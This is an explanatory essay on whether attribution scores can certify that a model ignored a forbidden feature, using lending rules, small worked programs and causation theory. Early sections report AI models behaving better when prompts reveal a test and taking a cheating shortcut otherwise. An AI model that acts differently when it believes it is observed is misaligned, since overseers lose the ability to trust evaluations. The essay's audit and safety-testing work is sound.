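# Can attribution methods certify that a model did not use a forbidden feature?

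## What would it mean to certify that a model did not use a feature?

Attribution methods score how much each part of a model's input, or each internal part of the model, contributed to an output. Researchers built them to explain models' behaviour, but auditors would also like to use them to certify that a decision did not depend on a *forbidden feature*, a property of the input that a rule bars from playing any role in the decision. If that feature scores zero, or if removing it leaves the output unchanged, an auditor may want to conclude that the model did not use it. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "use" means and on how much the auditor was able to check.

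A lender in the United States that uses a model to decide credit applications is subject to Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a creditor "shall not consider" sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, and shall not "take a prohibited basis into account" in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. Neither phrase translates directly into a test that an engineer could run.

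*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety testing relies on an unstated assumption that a language model's behaviour under test predicts its behaviour in deployment. The assumption fails if the model behaves well because the prompt looks like a test. The forbidden feature here is an evaluation cue, meaning any sign in the input that a test is under way. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a rule to this effect: "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

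Models do break this rule. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the top of the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the same line moved the rate only from 57% to 53%, and an auditor who had tested only that model could easily have reported that the cue made no difference. (peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.)

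### Features, components and interventions

Here, a *feature* is always a property of the input, such as the sex on an application form or a sentence in a prompt that gives away a test. A *component* is an internal part of the network. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. A neuron is one position in one of these lists, an attention head is a sub-unit that carries information from one word of a text to another, and a direction is a weighted mix of many neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses "component" only for neurons and attention heads, because finding a meaningful direction takes extra tools, such as a separately trained classifier. For convenience, we use the word for directions too.

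*Ablation* means removing a feature or component, or replacing its value, and measuring how the output changes. A network needs a number in every position, so removing a component means choosing a substitute value. Researchers have used zero, the component's average over many texts, and its value on a different input. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that zero is hard to justify unless the component is normally zero.

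Replacing a component's value with its value from another input is called *activation patching*. In Mueller's example of grammatical agreement, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The researcher runs the model on the plural prompt and records one component's value, then runs it on the singular prompt with the recorded value substituted. If this shifts the prediction towards "are", the component carries information about number. The lender's auditor could do the same with two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

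Researchers have already run interventions of this kind on evaluation cues. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic suppressed some internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then wrote much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

An *attribution method* condenses comparisons like these, or a mathematical shortcut for them, into one score per feature or component.

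One easy way to misread a null result is to treat changing an input's value as removing the input. Simas (2026) illustrates the difference with a small numerical example in *Less Is Harder Than More*, which can be adapted to the lender. Suppose a form records sex as female, male or undisclosed, and the model favours men but treats the other two entries alike. Swapping "female" for "undisclosed" changes no decision, but deleting the field would, because the rest of the form need not reveal which applicants are men.

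The other misreading is to treat a result about one component as a result about the feature. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit that separates function words (such as "the") from content words (such as "dog") changed next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to training having spread the distinction over many units, so that no single one was necessary. The recommended test ablates the whole direction, which removes the distinction from every unit at once.

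### Five senses of "use"

People who say that a model used an applicant's sex may mean any of the following.

1. *Dependence.* This decision depended on the feature. Had the applicant's sex been different and everything else the same, the decision would have been different. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence and lawyers call it but-for causation.
2. *Contribution.* The feature helped to produce this decision, whether or not the decision needed it. The philosophers' term for such a factor is an actual cause, and they disagree about how to define it.
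3. *Dependence elsewhere.* The feature would change the decision for some other applicant, even if it makes no difference for this one. When no such applicant is possible, the model has the property that computer scientists call noninterference: changing the feature never changes the output, whatever the other inputs.
4. *Reading.* The computation takes the feature in, whatever it then does with it.
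5. *Proxy use.* The model relies on a *proxy*, which is a permitted feature, or a quantity computed from permitted features, that predicts the forbidden one. A first name is an obvious proxy for sex.

Some of these senses entail others. If a decision depended on the applicant's sex, the model must have read it. The reverse does not hold, because a program can read a value and throw it away. So a model that never reads the forbidden feature does not use it in any of the first four senses. Simas observes that this is also the easy case to check, because an auditor can confirm by inspection that a program never reads a parameter. If the program does read it, showing that the value makes no difference requires an argument that covers every input the system accepts.

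Using a proxy for a feature is different from using the feature itself. Deleting the sex field prevents a model from reading it but leaves every proxy in place. Regulation B's current commentary only covers neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. The regulation's text is in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil society groups sued on 29 October 2026 over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three of the regulation's protections.

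Published measurements of evaluation awareness mix these senses or capture none of them. One common method is to ask the model whether an interaction is a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was working on the original prompt. A model that is able to spot a cue may not have spotted it at the time.

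Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 goes further. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the internal readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached 6 or more on 43% of transcripts. In the terms above, that is evidence of contribution, but it does not establish dependence, because the model might have made the same choices without the awareness. cheema criticises this gap, saying that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour.

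### What a certificate adds

The New York State Department of Financial Services (2021) investigated allegations that the underwriting of the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, discriminated against women. Its staff interviewed witnesses and applicants, read several thousand pages of records and analysed underwriting data for about 400,000 New Yorkers. As quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple*, the investigation "did not produce evidence of unlawful discrimination". This finding of "no effect seen" may well be correct, but it does not commit the department to a particular sense of "use" or to any claim about applicants outside the data.

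A *certificate of non-use* would guarantee that a model did not use a feature, under a stated definition of "use". It would also include its scope, its assumptions and a bound on how often it could be wrong.

Whether a model needs a feature can depend on which inputs the claim covers. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas audited a frozen classifier of handwritten digits whose input consists of sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. On the 510 distinct images held out for testing, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, so an auditor could have correctly declared the other five unnecessary for those images. Over all 4<sup>16</sup> (about 4.3 billion) combinations that the input format allows, the same classifier needs fifteen blocks. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.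 Simas could establish the result for all inputs without testing every combination only because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the inputs into a manageable number of boxes.

A certificate's scope also includes the exact feature tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an intervention study at OpenAI, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling the agent what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. On that evidence, a certificate that the agent did not use the bare cue "this is an evaluation" would have been defensible, but nearly useless to anyone worried about evaluation cues in general.

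One assumption is that the audited model is the one in service. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which checks explanations of a network's behaviour over 1,280 listed prompts, accordingly describes its result as a "precise certificate for a declared artifact and domain".

A proof or a complete enumeration leaves no error within its scope if its assumptions hold, but sampling always leaves some. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applications at random, flips the sex on each, and sees no decision change. If the true share of sex-dependent decisions were above 0.3%, the auditor would see no changes less than one time in twenty. So the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the share is at most about 0.3%. For a lender with a million applications a year, that still allows about 3,000 decisions that depend on sex.

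### Four small programs

The difference between dependence and contribution is easiest to see in programs small enough to check by hand. Let A be the forbidden feature and Q a permitted one, each either 0 or 1, and let Y = 1 mean approval. For the lender, A = 1 could mean a male applicant and Q = 1 an income above some threshold.

- The *parallel* program reads A and Q side by side: Y = A or Q.
- The *forbidden-first* program consults A and keeps Q in reserve: P = A, K = (Q and not P), Y = P or K.
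- The *permitted-first* program exchanges the two: P = Q, K = (A and not P), Y = P or K.
- The *cancelling* program reads only A, twice: B = A, C = not A, Y = (not B) and (not C).

In the two programs that take the features in order, P is the path that acts first, and K is a backup that can act only when P is 0.

| Input | Parallel | Forbidden-first | Permitted-first | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
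| A = 0, Q = 0 | **Y = 0** | P = 0, K = 0, **Y = 0** | P = 0, K = 0, **Y = 0** | B = 0, C = 1, **Y = 0** |
| A = 0, Q = 1 | **Y = 1** | P = 0, K = 1, **Y = 1** | P = 1, K = 0, **Y = 1** | B = 0, C = 1, **Y = 0** |
| A = 1, Q = 0 | **Y = 1** | P = 1, K = 0, **Y = 1** | P = 0, K = 1, **Y = 1** | B = 1, C = 0, **Y = 0** |
| A = 1, Q = 1 | **Y = 1** | P = 1, K = 0, **Y = 1** | P = 1, K = 0, **Y = 1** | B = 1, C = 0, **Y = 0** |

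The parallel, forbidden-first and permitted-first programs give the same decision on every row, approving anyone with A = 1 or Q = 1. They compute the same function, so nobody can tell them apart by feeding in applications and looking only at the decisions.

The applicant in the bottom row is a man with a high income. If we flip A to 0, all three programs still approve him, but their internal values respond differently. In the forbidden-first program, P drops from 1 to 0, the backup K switches on, and the program approves him through K. In the permitted-first program, no intermediate value changes, because Q was already enough for approval and K was 0 before and after the flip. Most people will want to say that this man's sex got him approved in the forbidden-first program and played no part in the permitted-first one. In the parallel program, two sufficient reasons were present together,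 and people's intuitions are less certain.

The same programs also apply to the safety test. Here Y = 1 means that the model leaves the shortcut alone, A means that the prompt shows signs of a test, and Q means that the instructions forbid the shortcut. When a test prompt also forbids the shortcut, deleting the signs of a test doesn't change the behavior, even for a forbidden-first model that left the shortcut alone because of those signs.

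All three programs do depend on A elsewhere. When Q = 0, flipping A turns an approval into a refusal. An auditor who tries every row will find this, but one who works from past records may not. If every man in the records has a high income and every woman a low one, only the top and bottom rows occur, and a rule that looks at Q alone reproduces each decision. Simas makes the same point about two settings that always occur together. Either one alone is enough to recover the response until the missing combinations are included.

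The cancelling program comes from an example in Beckers (2022), *Causal Explanations and XAI*, in which a firm hires a candidate if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects the application. Billy dislikes religious people and rejects them (B = 1 when A = 1). Cindy dislikes non-religious people and rejects them (C = 1 when A = 0). Nobody gets the job, so the outcome never depends on religion, and noninterference holds on every row. Yet a religious candidate lost the job because Billy objected to religion, and Beckers judges that outcome unfair where religion is a protected characteristic. A program that returned 0 without reading the application would compute the same function.

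## What does an attribution score of zero show?

An attribution score of zero shows only that the method's comparison yields no net difference, and each method makes a different comparison. Let f be the model's output, x the applicant's feature values, and b a *baseline*, a reference input whose values represent absent features. The four methods below cover most of what an auditor is likely to meet, and they define the score of feature i as follows.

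- *Occlusion*, the ablation of a single feature, is the change in output when the baseline value replaces the actual one: f(x) − f(x with b<sub>i</sub> in place of x<sub>i</sub>).
- The *gradient* is the slope of the output in that feature at x: ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>.
- *Integrated Gradients* averages the slope along the straight line from b to x and multiplies it by the distance the feature travels: (x<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>(b + t(x − b)) dt.
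- The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Switch the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that feature i makes when its turn comes: Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In the last formula, n is the number of features and S runs over the sets of features that leave out i. The *value function* v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Other choices of v are possible, and much of the dispute below depends on which one is used.

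An exact Shapley calculation covers every subset of the features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this is intractable (NP-hard) in general, so practitioners mostly use SHAP, a software tool that approximates it. Most of the failures described here affect the exact values too, so a better approximation would not fix them.

### Two functions worked by hand

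The man with a high income, in the bottom row of the four small programs, has A = 1 and Q = 1. The baseline is A = 0 and Q = 0. The parallel, forbidden-first and permitted-first programs all compute "A or Q". Computing gradients requires a formula that is also defined for inputs between 0 and 1, such as A + Q − AQ.

Occlusion of A compares f(1,1) = 1 with f(0,1) = 1 and gives 0. The gradient with respect to A is 1 − Q, which is also 0 at Q = 1. Integrated Gradients averages this gradient along the line A = Q = t, where it falls steadily from 1 to 0, and gives 1/2. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second leaves the output at 1, so the average is again 1/2.

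"Exclusive or" (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, and its formula is A + Q − 2AQ. A lender with this rule would refuse a man with a high income and approve a woman with the same income. Occlusion gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 0 − 1 = −1, and the gradient is 1 − 2Q = −1. On the line A = Q = t, the slope 1 − 2t runs from 1 down to −1, so Integrated Gradients gives 0. In the Shapley calculation, A raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, which also averages to 0.

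| Score of A at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | A or Q | A xor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, Shapley and Integrated Gradients give sex a score of zero for a man whom the lender would have approved had he been a woman. His rejection therefore has a but-for dependence on sex. In the left-hand column, occlusion and the gradient give zero, although the same function depends on sex for every applicant with a low income. A zero from either pair of methods does not imply a zero from the other.

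In the Shapley and Integrated Gradients entries, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and the two features split this total equally because they play interchangeable roles. For "A or Q" the total is 1, so each feature gets half. For XOR the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0) are the same, so each feature gets zero.

The XOR score of zero is misleading because positive and negative steps in the Shapley average cancel. Suppose the auditor knew beforehand that being male can never turn an approval into a refusal. Then no step could be negative, and the average could be zero only if every step was zero. In this two-feature case, a single score of zero would then establish noninterference. But the auditor can't learn this from the score, and real effects do go in both directions. For instance, Hsu and Arnesen's agents did better or worse depending on whether the description of what the evaluation measured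 was correct.

### When a score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure is general. They were worried about people who already draw the inference, and they quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

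Their theorem covers every method with two properties. *Completeness* means the scores add up to the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

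The theorem also requires a class of models that can combine whatever behaviour the auditor is asking about near x with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks can do this. The feature must also vary continuously around x, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover yes/no fields such as sex, but the XOR example does. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

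A model with one feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. By completeness, the feature's score is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline, and that is all the auditor learns. Let f(x) = x, with a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the score is 0, although the output moves one for one with the feature. Conversely, a model that is constant near x can have any score, depending on its values farther from x. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs of which only one matters.

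Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's inference as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output doesn't respond to the feature near x, and the alternative that it responds in some particular way. The auditor sees only the score and decides, perhaps with the help of a coin, whether to reject the null. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping a true null, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting a false one, each taken for the worst model that fits the description. The result is that for any complete and linear method

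specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Randomly flagging 95% of models as using the feature, without looking at them, has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 5%. No rule based on the attribution score can beat that trade-off. If a rule catches every kind of model that depends on the feature 95% of the time, it will clear some models that don't depend on the feature at most 5% of the time.

This is a worst-case result, and an auditor could reasonably object that such models may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think they are not. One is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = ax<sup>n</sup> − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in a quarter to a half of draws.

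The other answer is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of them images. For each dataset, the experiments used ten networks trained from different random starting points and 20 test examples. They measured each feature's true effect by moving that feature alone up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They then tested whether the scores predicted that raising a feature would raise the output, and whether they predicted that the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which is close to the auditor's question.

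SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near x, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data had learned fairly simple functions. No one in these experiments was trying to fool an auditor, but a developer can also train a model so that its attribution scores are misleading.

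They recommend defining the question concretely and then testing the model directly. To learn whether the output responds to a feature, an auditor can change the feature and observe the output. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, they can calculate how many queries are needed to detect an output change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries, the test never flags an insensitive model, and it catches a sensitive one with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)<sup>n</sup>. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a detection probability of at least about 92%.

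The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The lender's auditor needs only one extra query to test a single yes/no field for a single applicant, and so doesn't need an attribution score to establish dependence.

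The theorem does not cover the gradient, which is linear but not complete. The gradient reliably detects responses to sufficiently small changes, but it has other limits. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the auditor still considers possible. By that standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. A direct query, such as flipping one applicant's sex, still settles whether that decision depended on sex, but the auditor can't extend the finding to other applicants without further assumptions.

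### Relevant features that score zero

A separate criticism is based on logic. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to some sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. They then ask whether Shapley values distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones.

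Their value function v(S) averages the output over all possible ways of filling in the missing features, each equally likely, instead of filling them in from one fixed baseline as above. At (1,1), A now scores −1/4 in the XOR example and 1/8 for "A or Q". This fixes the XOR example, but the method can still fail in other cases.

One of their counterexamples can be adapted to the lender. Suppose the program approves a woman if she has savings and a man if he has a high income. When it approves a man who has both, the Shapley values are 1/8 for savings, 3/8 for income and exactly 0 for sex.

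To see where the zero comes from, follow the average output as the applicant's sex becomes known.

| Already known | Average output before | After learning that he is male | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Savings | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| High income | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle rows have equal weight and cancel, so the score for sex is zero. But this lender applies different criteria to men and women, and sex is relevant to the approval because "male with a high income" is a sufficient reason for it and "high income" alone is not.

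Irrelevant features can also receive nonzero scores. In another of their examples, the first feature alone determines the decision, but the two irrelevant features score 0.083 and −0.042.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that, for arbitrarily large numbers of features, there are functions in which a relevant feature scores zero. Their lower bound on the number of these functions is 2 out of 256 with three yes/no features, and 14 out of about 4.3 billion with five. They call the bounds loose, and the true numbers may be far larger, but the proof does not show that such functions are common.

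*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) measures how often an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. This happened in 151 of 768 possible cases (19.7%) for a published decision tree for medical diagnosis, and in 82 of 486 (about 17%) for another that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five classifiers built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

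These percentages measure wrong rankings, but false zeros matter more to an auditor who wants to certify non-use. Huang and Marques-Silva report only two false zeros for the medical tree. In both cases, the patient's zone of residence (rural, peri-urban or urban) was relevant but scored zero, so an auditor relying on the scores would have wrongly cleared it. Gender was irrelevant but had a tiny nonzero score.

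### Is the value function at fault?

A natural objection is that attribution and relevance are different measures, so nobody should expect them to agree. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that early advocates of Shapley values for explanation promised that a feature with no influence would get a contribution of zero. But an auditor needs the converse, that a feature with a contribution of zero had no influence. On one reading of "influence", Shapley values can fully satisfy what the advocates promised and still give zero to a feature that decides the case.

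The critics themselves have given the best-developed reply. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that the Shapley formula is sound and that the problem comes solely from the value function. Its example is a tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the tree outputs 1 without using the second. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when the second is 0.

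At the input (1,1), the average output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 5/4 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. Learning the first feature therefore raises the average by 1/4 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if the second is known. The first feature's score is the mean of these two changes, which is 0. The second feature's score is 1/4.

The second feature's score of 1/4 is defensible if the question is whether the feature matters for other inputs, since it matters whenever the first feature is 0. The first feature's score of zero is much harder to defend. Changing that feature from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 3/2, so the output depended on it in the simplest sense.

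Létoffé and colleagues propose a value function that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, or one close enough to count as the same, and 0 otherwise. It does not use averages. With this function, the first feature of the tree scores 1 and the second scores 0. For both "A or Q" and XOR, A scores 1/2 at (1,1). They prove that a score under this function is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant to the decision. However, computing these scores is NP-hard even for some kinds of classifier whose ordinary scores are quick to compute.

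In *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), the same three researchers offer a practical way to estimate the corrected scores. They also say that value functions with a fixed baseline are inadequate, which fits the XOR result above. In one of their examples, the two features that together determine the prediction both score exactly zero, while the two irrelevant features get nonzero scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still locates the fault in the value function, not in Shapley's formula.

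Some researchers question whether attribution methods can keep Shapley's formula. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) separates the choice of value function from the choice of rule for combining its values, and questions whether the axioms behind Shapley's rule matter for attribution. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about measuring responsibility for the answers to database queries, suggests that other measures derived from the Shapley value could address SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

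The corrected score is a clear improvement for an auditor, but a zero applies to only one decision. Under "A or Q", when a woman has a high income, that alone is a sufficient reason for approval, so sex is irrelevant and scores zero. But when income is low, the same program's decision depends on sex.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) keep a standard SHAP value function, which fills in missing features with values drawn from the data. They ask at which inputs a feature's scores must be zero before it is safe to discard that feature. Zeros on all the real data are not enough. In their example, the data points lie on a ring and the first feature scores zero at every one of them, but the function being explained visibly varies with that feature around the ring.

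The XOR lender gives an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose half the records are of men with high incomes and half are of women with low incomes. The lender refuses them all. If missing values are drawn from these records, sex scores zero for every applicant on file, even though the lender would have approved each of them with the other sex on the form. Scores for combinations absent from the records reveal this dependence. For a man with a low income, sex scores 1/2.

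Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this repair works in general. Their *extended support* contains, roughly, every combination of values that the individual features take somewhere in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on that feature there. In practice, the auditor shuffles each column of the data table separately, computes the scores on the shuffled rows and averages their absolute values, so that positive and negative scores can't cancel. A small average guarantees that the feature has only a small effect on predictions over the shuffled data. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, even when it approximates the true SHAP values badly.

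So scores can support a certificate of noninterference if the auditor computes them over all these combinations, not just for the applicants on file. A finite sample still leaves a margin of error, as it did for the auditor who flipped the sex on 1,000 applications.

### Different programs with the same scores

Even perfect scores at every input would not show how a program computes its function, which an auditor may want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as taking a function, a baseline and an input, so programs that compute the same function get the same scores. At (1,1), A gets an occlusion score of 0 and a baseline Shapley value of 1/2 in the parallel, forbidden-first and permitted-first programs, although sex seems to play a different part in each.

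Gradients can seem to be an exception, but only because of how the programs' logic is translated into arithmetic so that it can be differentiated. Because P and K are never both 1, the final step "P or K" can become either P + K or P + K − PK. With the first translation, both ordered programs reduce to A + Q − AQ, and A's gradient at (1,1) is 0 in each. With the second, the gradient is 1 in the forbidden-first program and 0 in the permitted-first one, which matches most people's intuition. The two translations differ only at fractional values such as A = 0.9, which no application contains.

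The cancelling program is a harder case. Its output is always 0, so occlusion and Shapley values assign A a score of zero at every input. These scores correctly indicate noninterference, but they don't address Billy's objection to religion. To distinguish this program from one that never reads the application, an auditor has to look at the intermediate values and needs an account of what it means to contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway.

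## Can something be a cause when removing it changes nothing?

On the simplest theory of causation, something cannot be a cause if removing it changes nothing. David Hume wrote of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, turned this remark into a theory. He took "without c, e would not have happened" to mean that, of the possible worlds where c is absent, those most like ours also lack e. To imagine c absent, we change as little as possible just before c and leave c's own causes alone. An ablation does this in a program by overwriting one value and recomputing only the later steps.

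Lewis held that dependence of this kind is enough for causation, but he did not claim that causation requires it. For example, three of the four small programs still approve the man in the bottom row if we flip only his sex or only his income. If causation required dependence, neither feature would have caused his approval in those programs, even though they use no other features.

The parallel program is a case of *overdetermination*, in which two factors are present, each is enough to produce the outcome, and both have an equal claim to be causes. The two ordered programs are cases of *preemption*, in which one factor produces the outcome and another would have produced it if the first had not. In the usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. In the forbidden-first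 program, A corresponds to Suzy's throw, Q to Billy's throw, P to Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and K to Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact.

### Chains of dependence

Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of one or more intermediate steps. If d would not have happened without c, and e would not have happened without d, then c is a cause of e, even if e would still have happened without c.

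Whether this works depends on what keeps the backup switched off. In a variant of the forbidden-first program, K checks A directly, so K = (Q and not A). Every value in the table stays the same. P depends on A. The approval depends on P, because if we overwrite P with 0 and leave A at 1, K stays off and the program refuses the man. A chain therefore leads from his sex to his approval. In the forbidden-first program itself, K checks P, so overwriting P with 0 switches K on. The program still approves him, and the chain breaks.

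Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) divides these cases into early and late preemption. Suzy's throw is a late case. If her rock had vanished in midair, Billy's would still have broken the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight.

Lewis set aside symmetrical overdetermination because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that doubts about preemption later led him to revise his theory fairly radically. In the revised theory (*Causation as Influence*, Lewis 2004), c causes e if changing when or how c happens would change when or how e happens. Hall answers with a counterexample from Steve Yablo. Suzy's throw breaks a bottle, but Billy has also thrown a "Smart Rock" that would have shattered it at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way had her throw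 differed at all. Yes/no decisions raise this problem even without a Smart Rock, because a bare approval has no time or manner that could vary.

### Sufficient sets

Another tradition, as Lewis summarises it, defines a cause as any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a well-known version, the *INUS condition*, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The legal scholar Richard Wright later coined the name *NESS test*, for a necessary element of a sufficient set. "Necessary" here means only that the set would no longer guarantee the outcome without the factor. The outcome might still occur through a different set.

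In the parallel program, sex passes the NESS test because A = 1 guarantees approval by itself. This is essentially the criterion of relevance that Huang and Marques-Silva used against Shapley values. Its weakness is that, if we judge sufficiency only from inputs and outputs, sex also passes in the permitted-first program, which computes the same function. Lewis objected more generally that a preempted factor can belong to a minimal sufficient set without having caused anything. The test makes the opposite error on the cancelling program. That program rejects everyone, so no fact about the candidate is needed to guarantee rejection, and religion is not a necessary element of any sufficient set.

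### Dependence and production

Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations, so no single definition could succeed. One is counterfactual dependence, which he calls *dependence*. The other is *production*, which is what we mean when we say that one event brought another about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering didn't depend on it.

Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's stories, Billy, hundreds of miles from Suzy's bomber, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot it down. Her bombing raid depends on his shot, but no physical process connects the two. Similarly, a lender could run a fraud check on applications but switch it off for men. If the check would have blocked a man's application, his approval would depend on his sex, even if his sex added nothing to the case for approving him.

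According to Hall, production runs through a connected series of intermediate steps, and whether a process counts as production depends only on the process itself, not on whether something else could have produced the same result. We can use this to tell the ordered programs apart. If we rerun the forbidden-first program with a low income, there is no backup. The steps from A through P to Y have the same values as before, and the approval now depends on A, so A also produced the approval in the original run. In the permitted-first program, lowering the income changes the steps themselves, because K is 0 in the original run and 1 in the new one. A's effect in the new run is therefore not evidence that A helped produce the approval in the original.

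Hall also offers an analysis of production, but he calls it speculative and is much more confident that production and dependence are distinct. The distinction is useful to an auditor even without that analysis, because flipping a feature and watching the output tests only for dependence.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential formal account. They describe a situation with *structural equations*, each of which computes one variable from others. The four small programs already have this form. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant.

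*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets out the original definition from 2001, the updated one from 2005 and Halpern's own modified one. In each, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it satisfies three conditions.

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted circumstances, changing X would have prevented φ. The versions differ over which circumstances they permit.
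- **AC3.** X is minimal. If X stands for several variables together, no smaller selection of them satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In the original version, AC2 divides the variables into a group Z, which contains X, and a group W, which contains the rest. It then has two parts.

- **(a)** For some values x′ and w, setting X to x′ and W to w prevents φ. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
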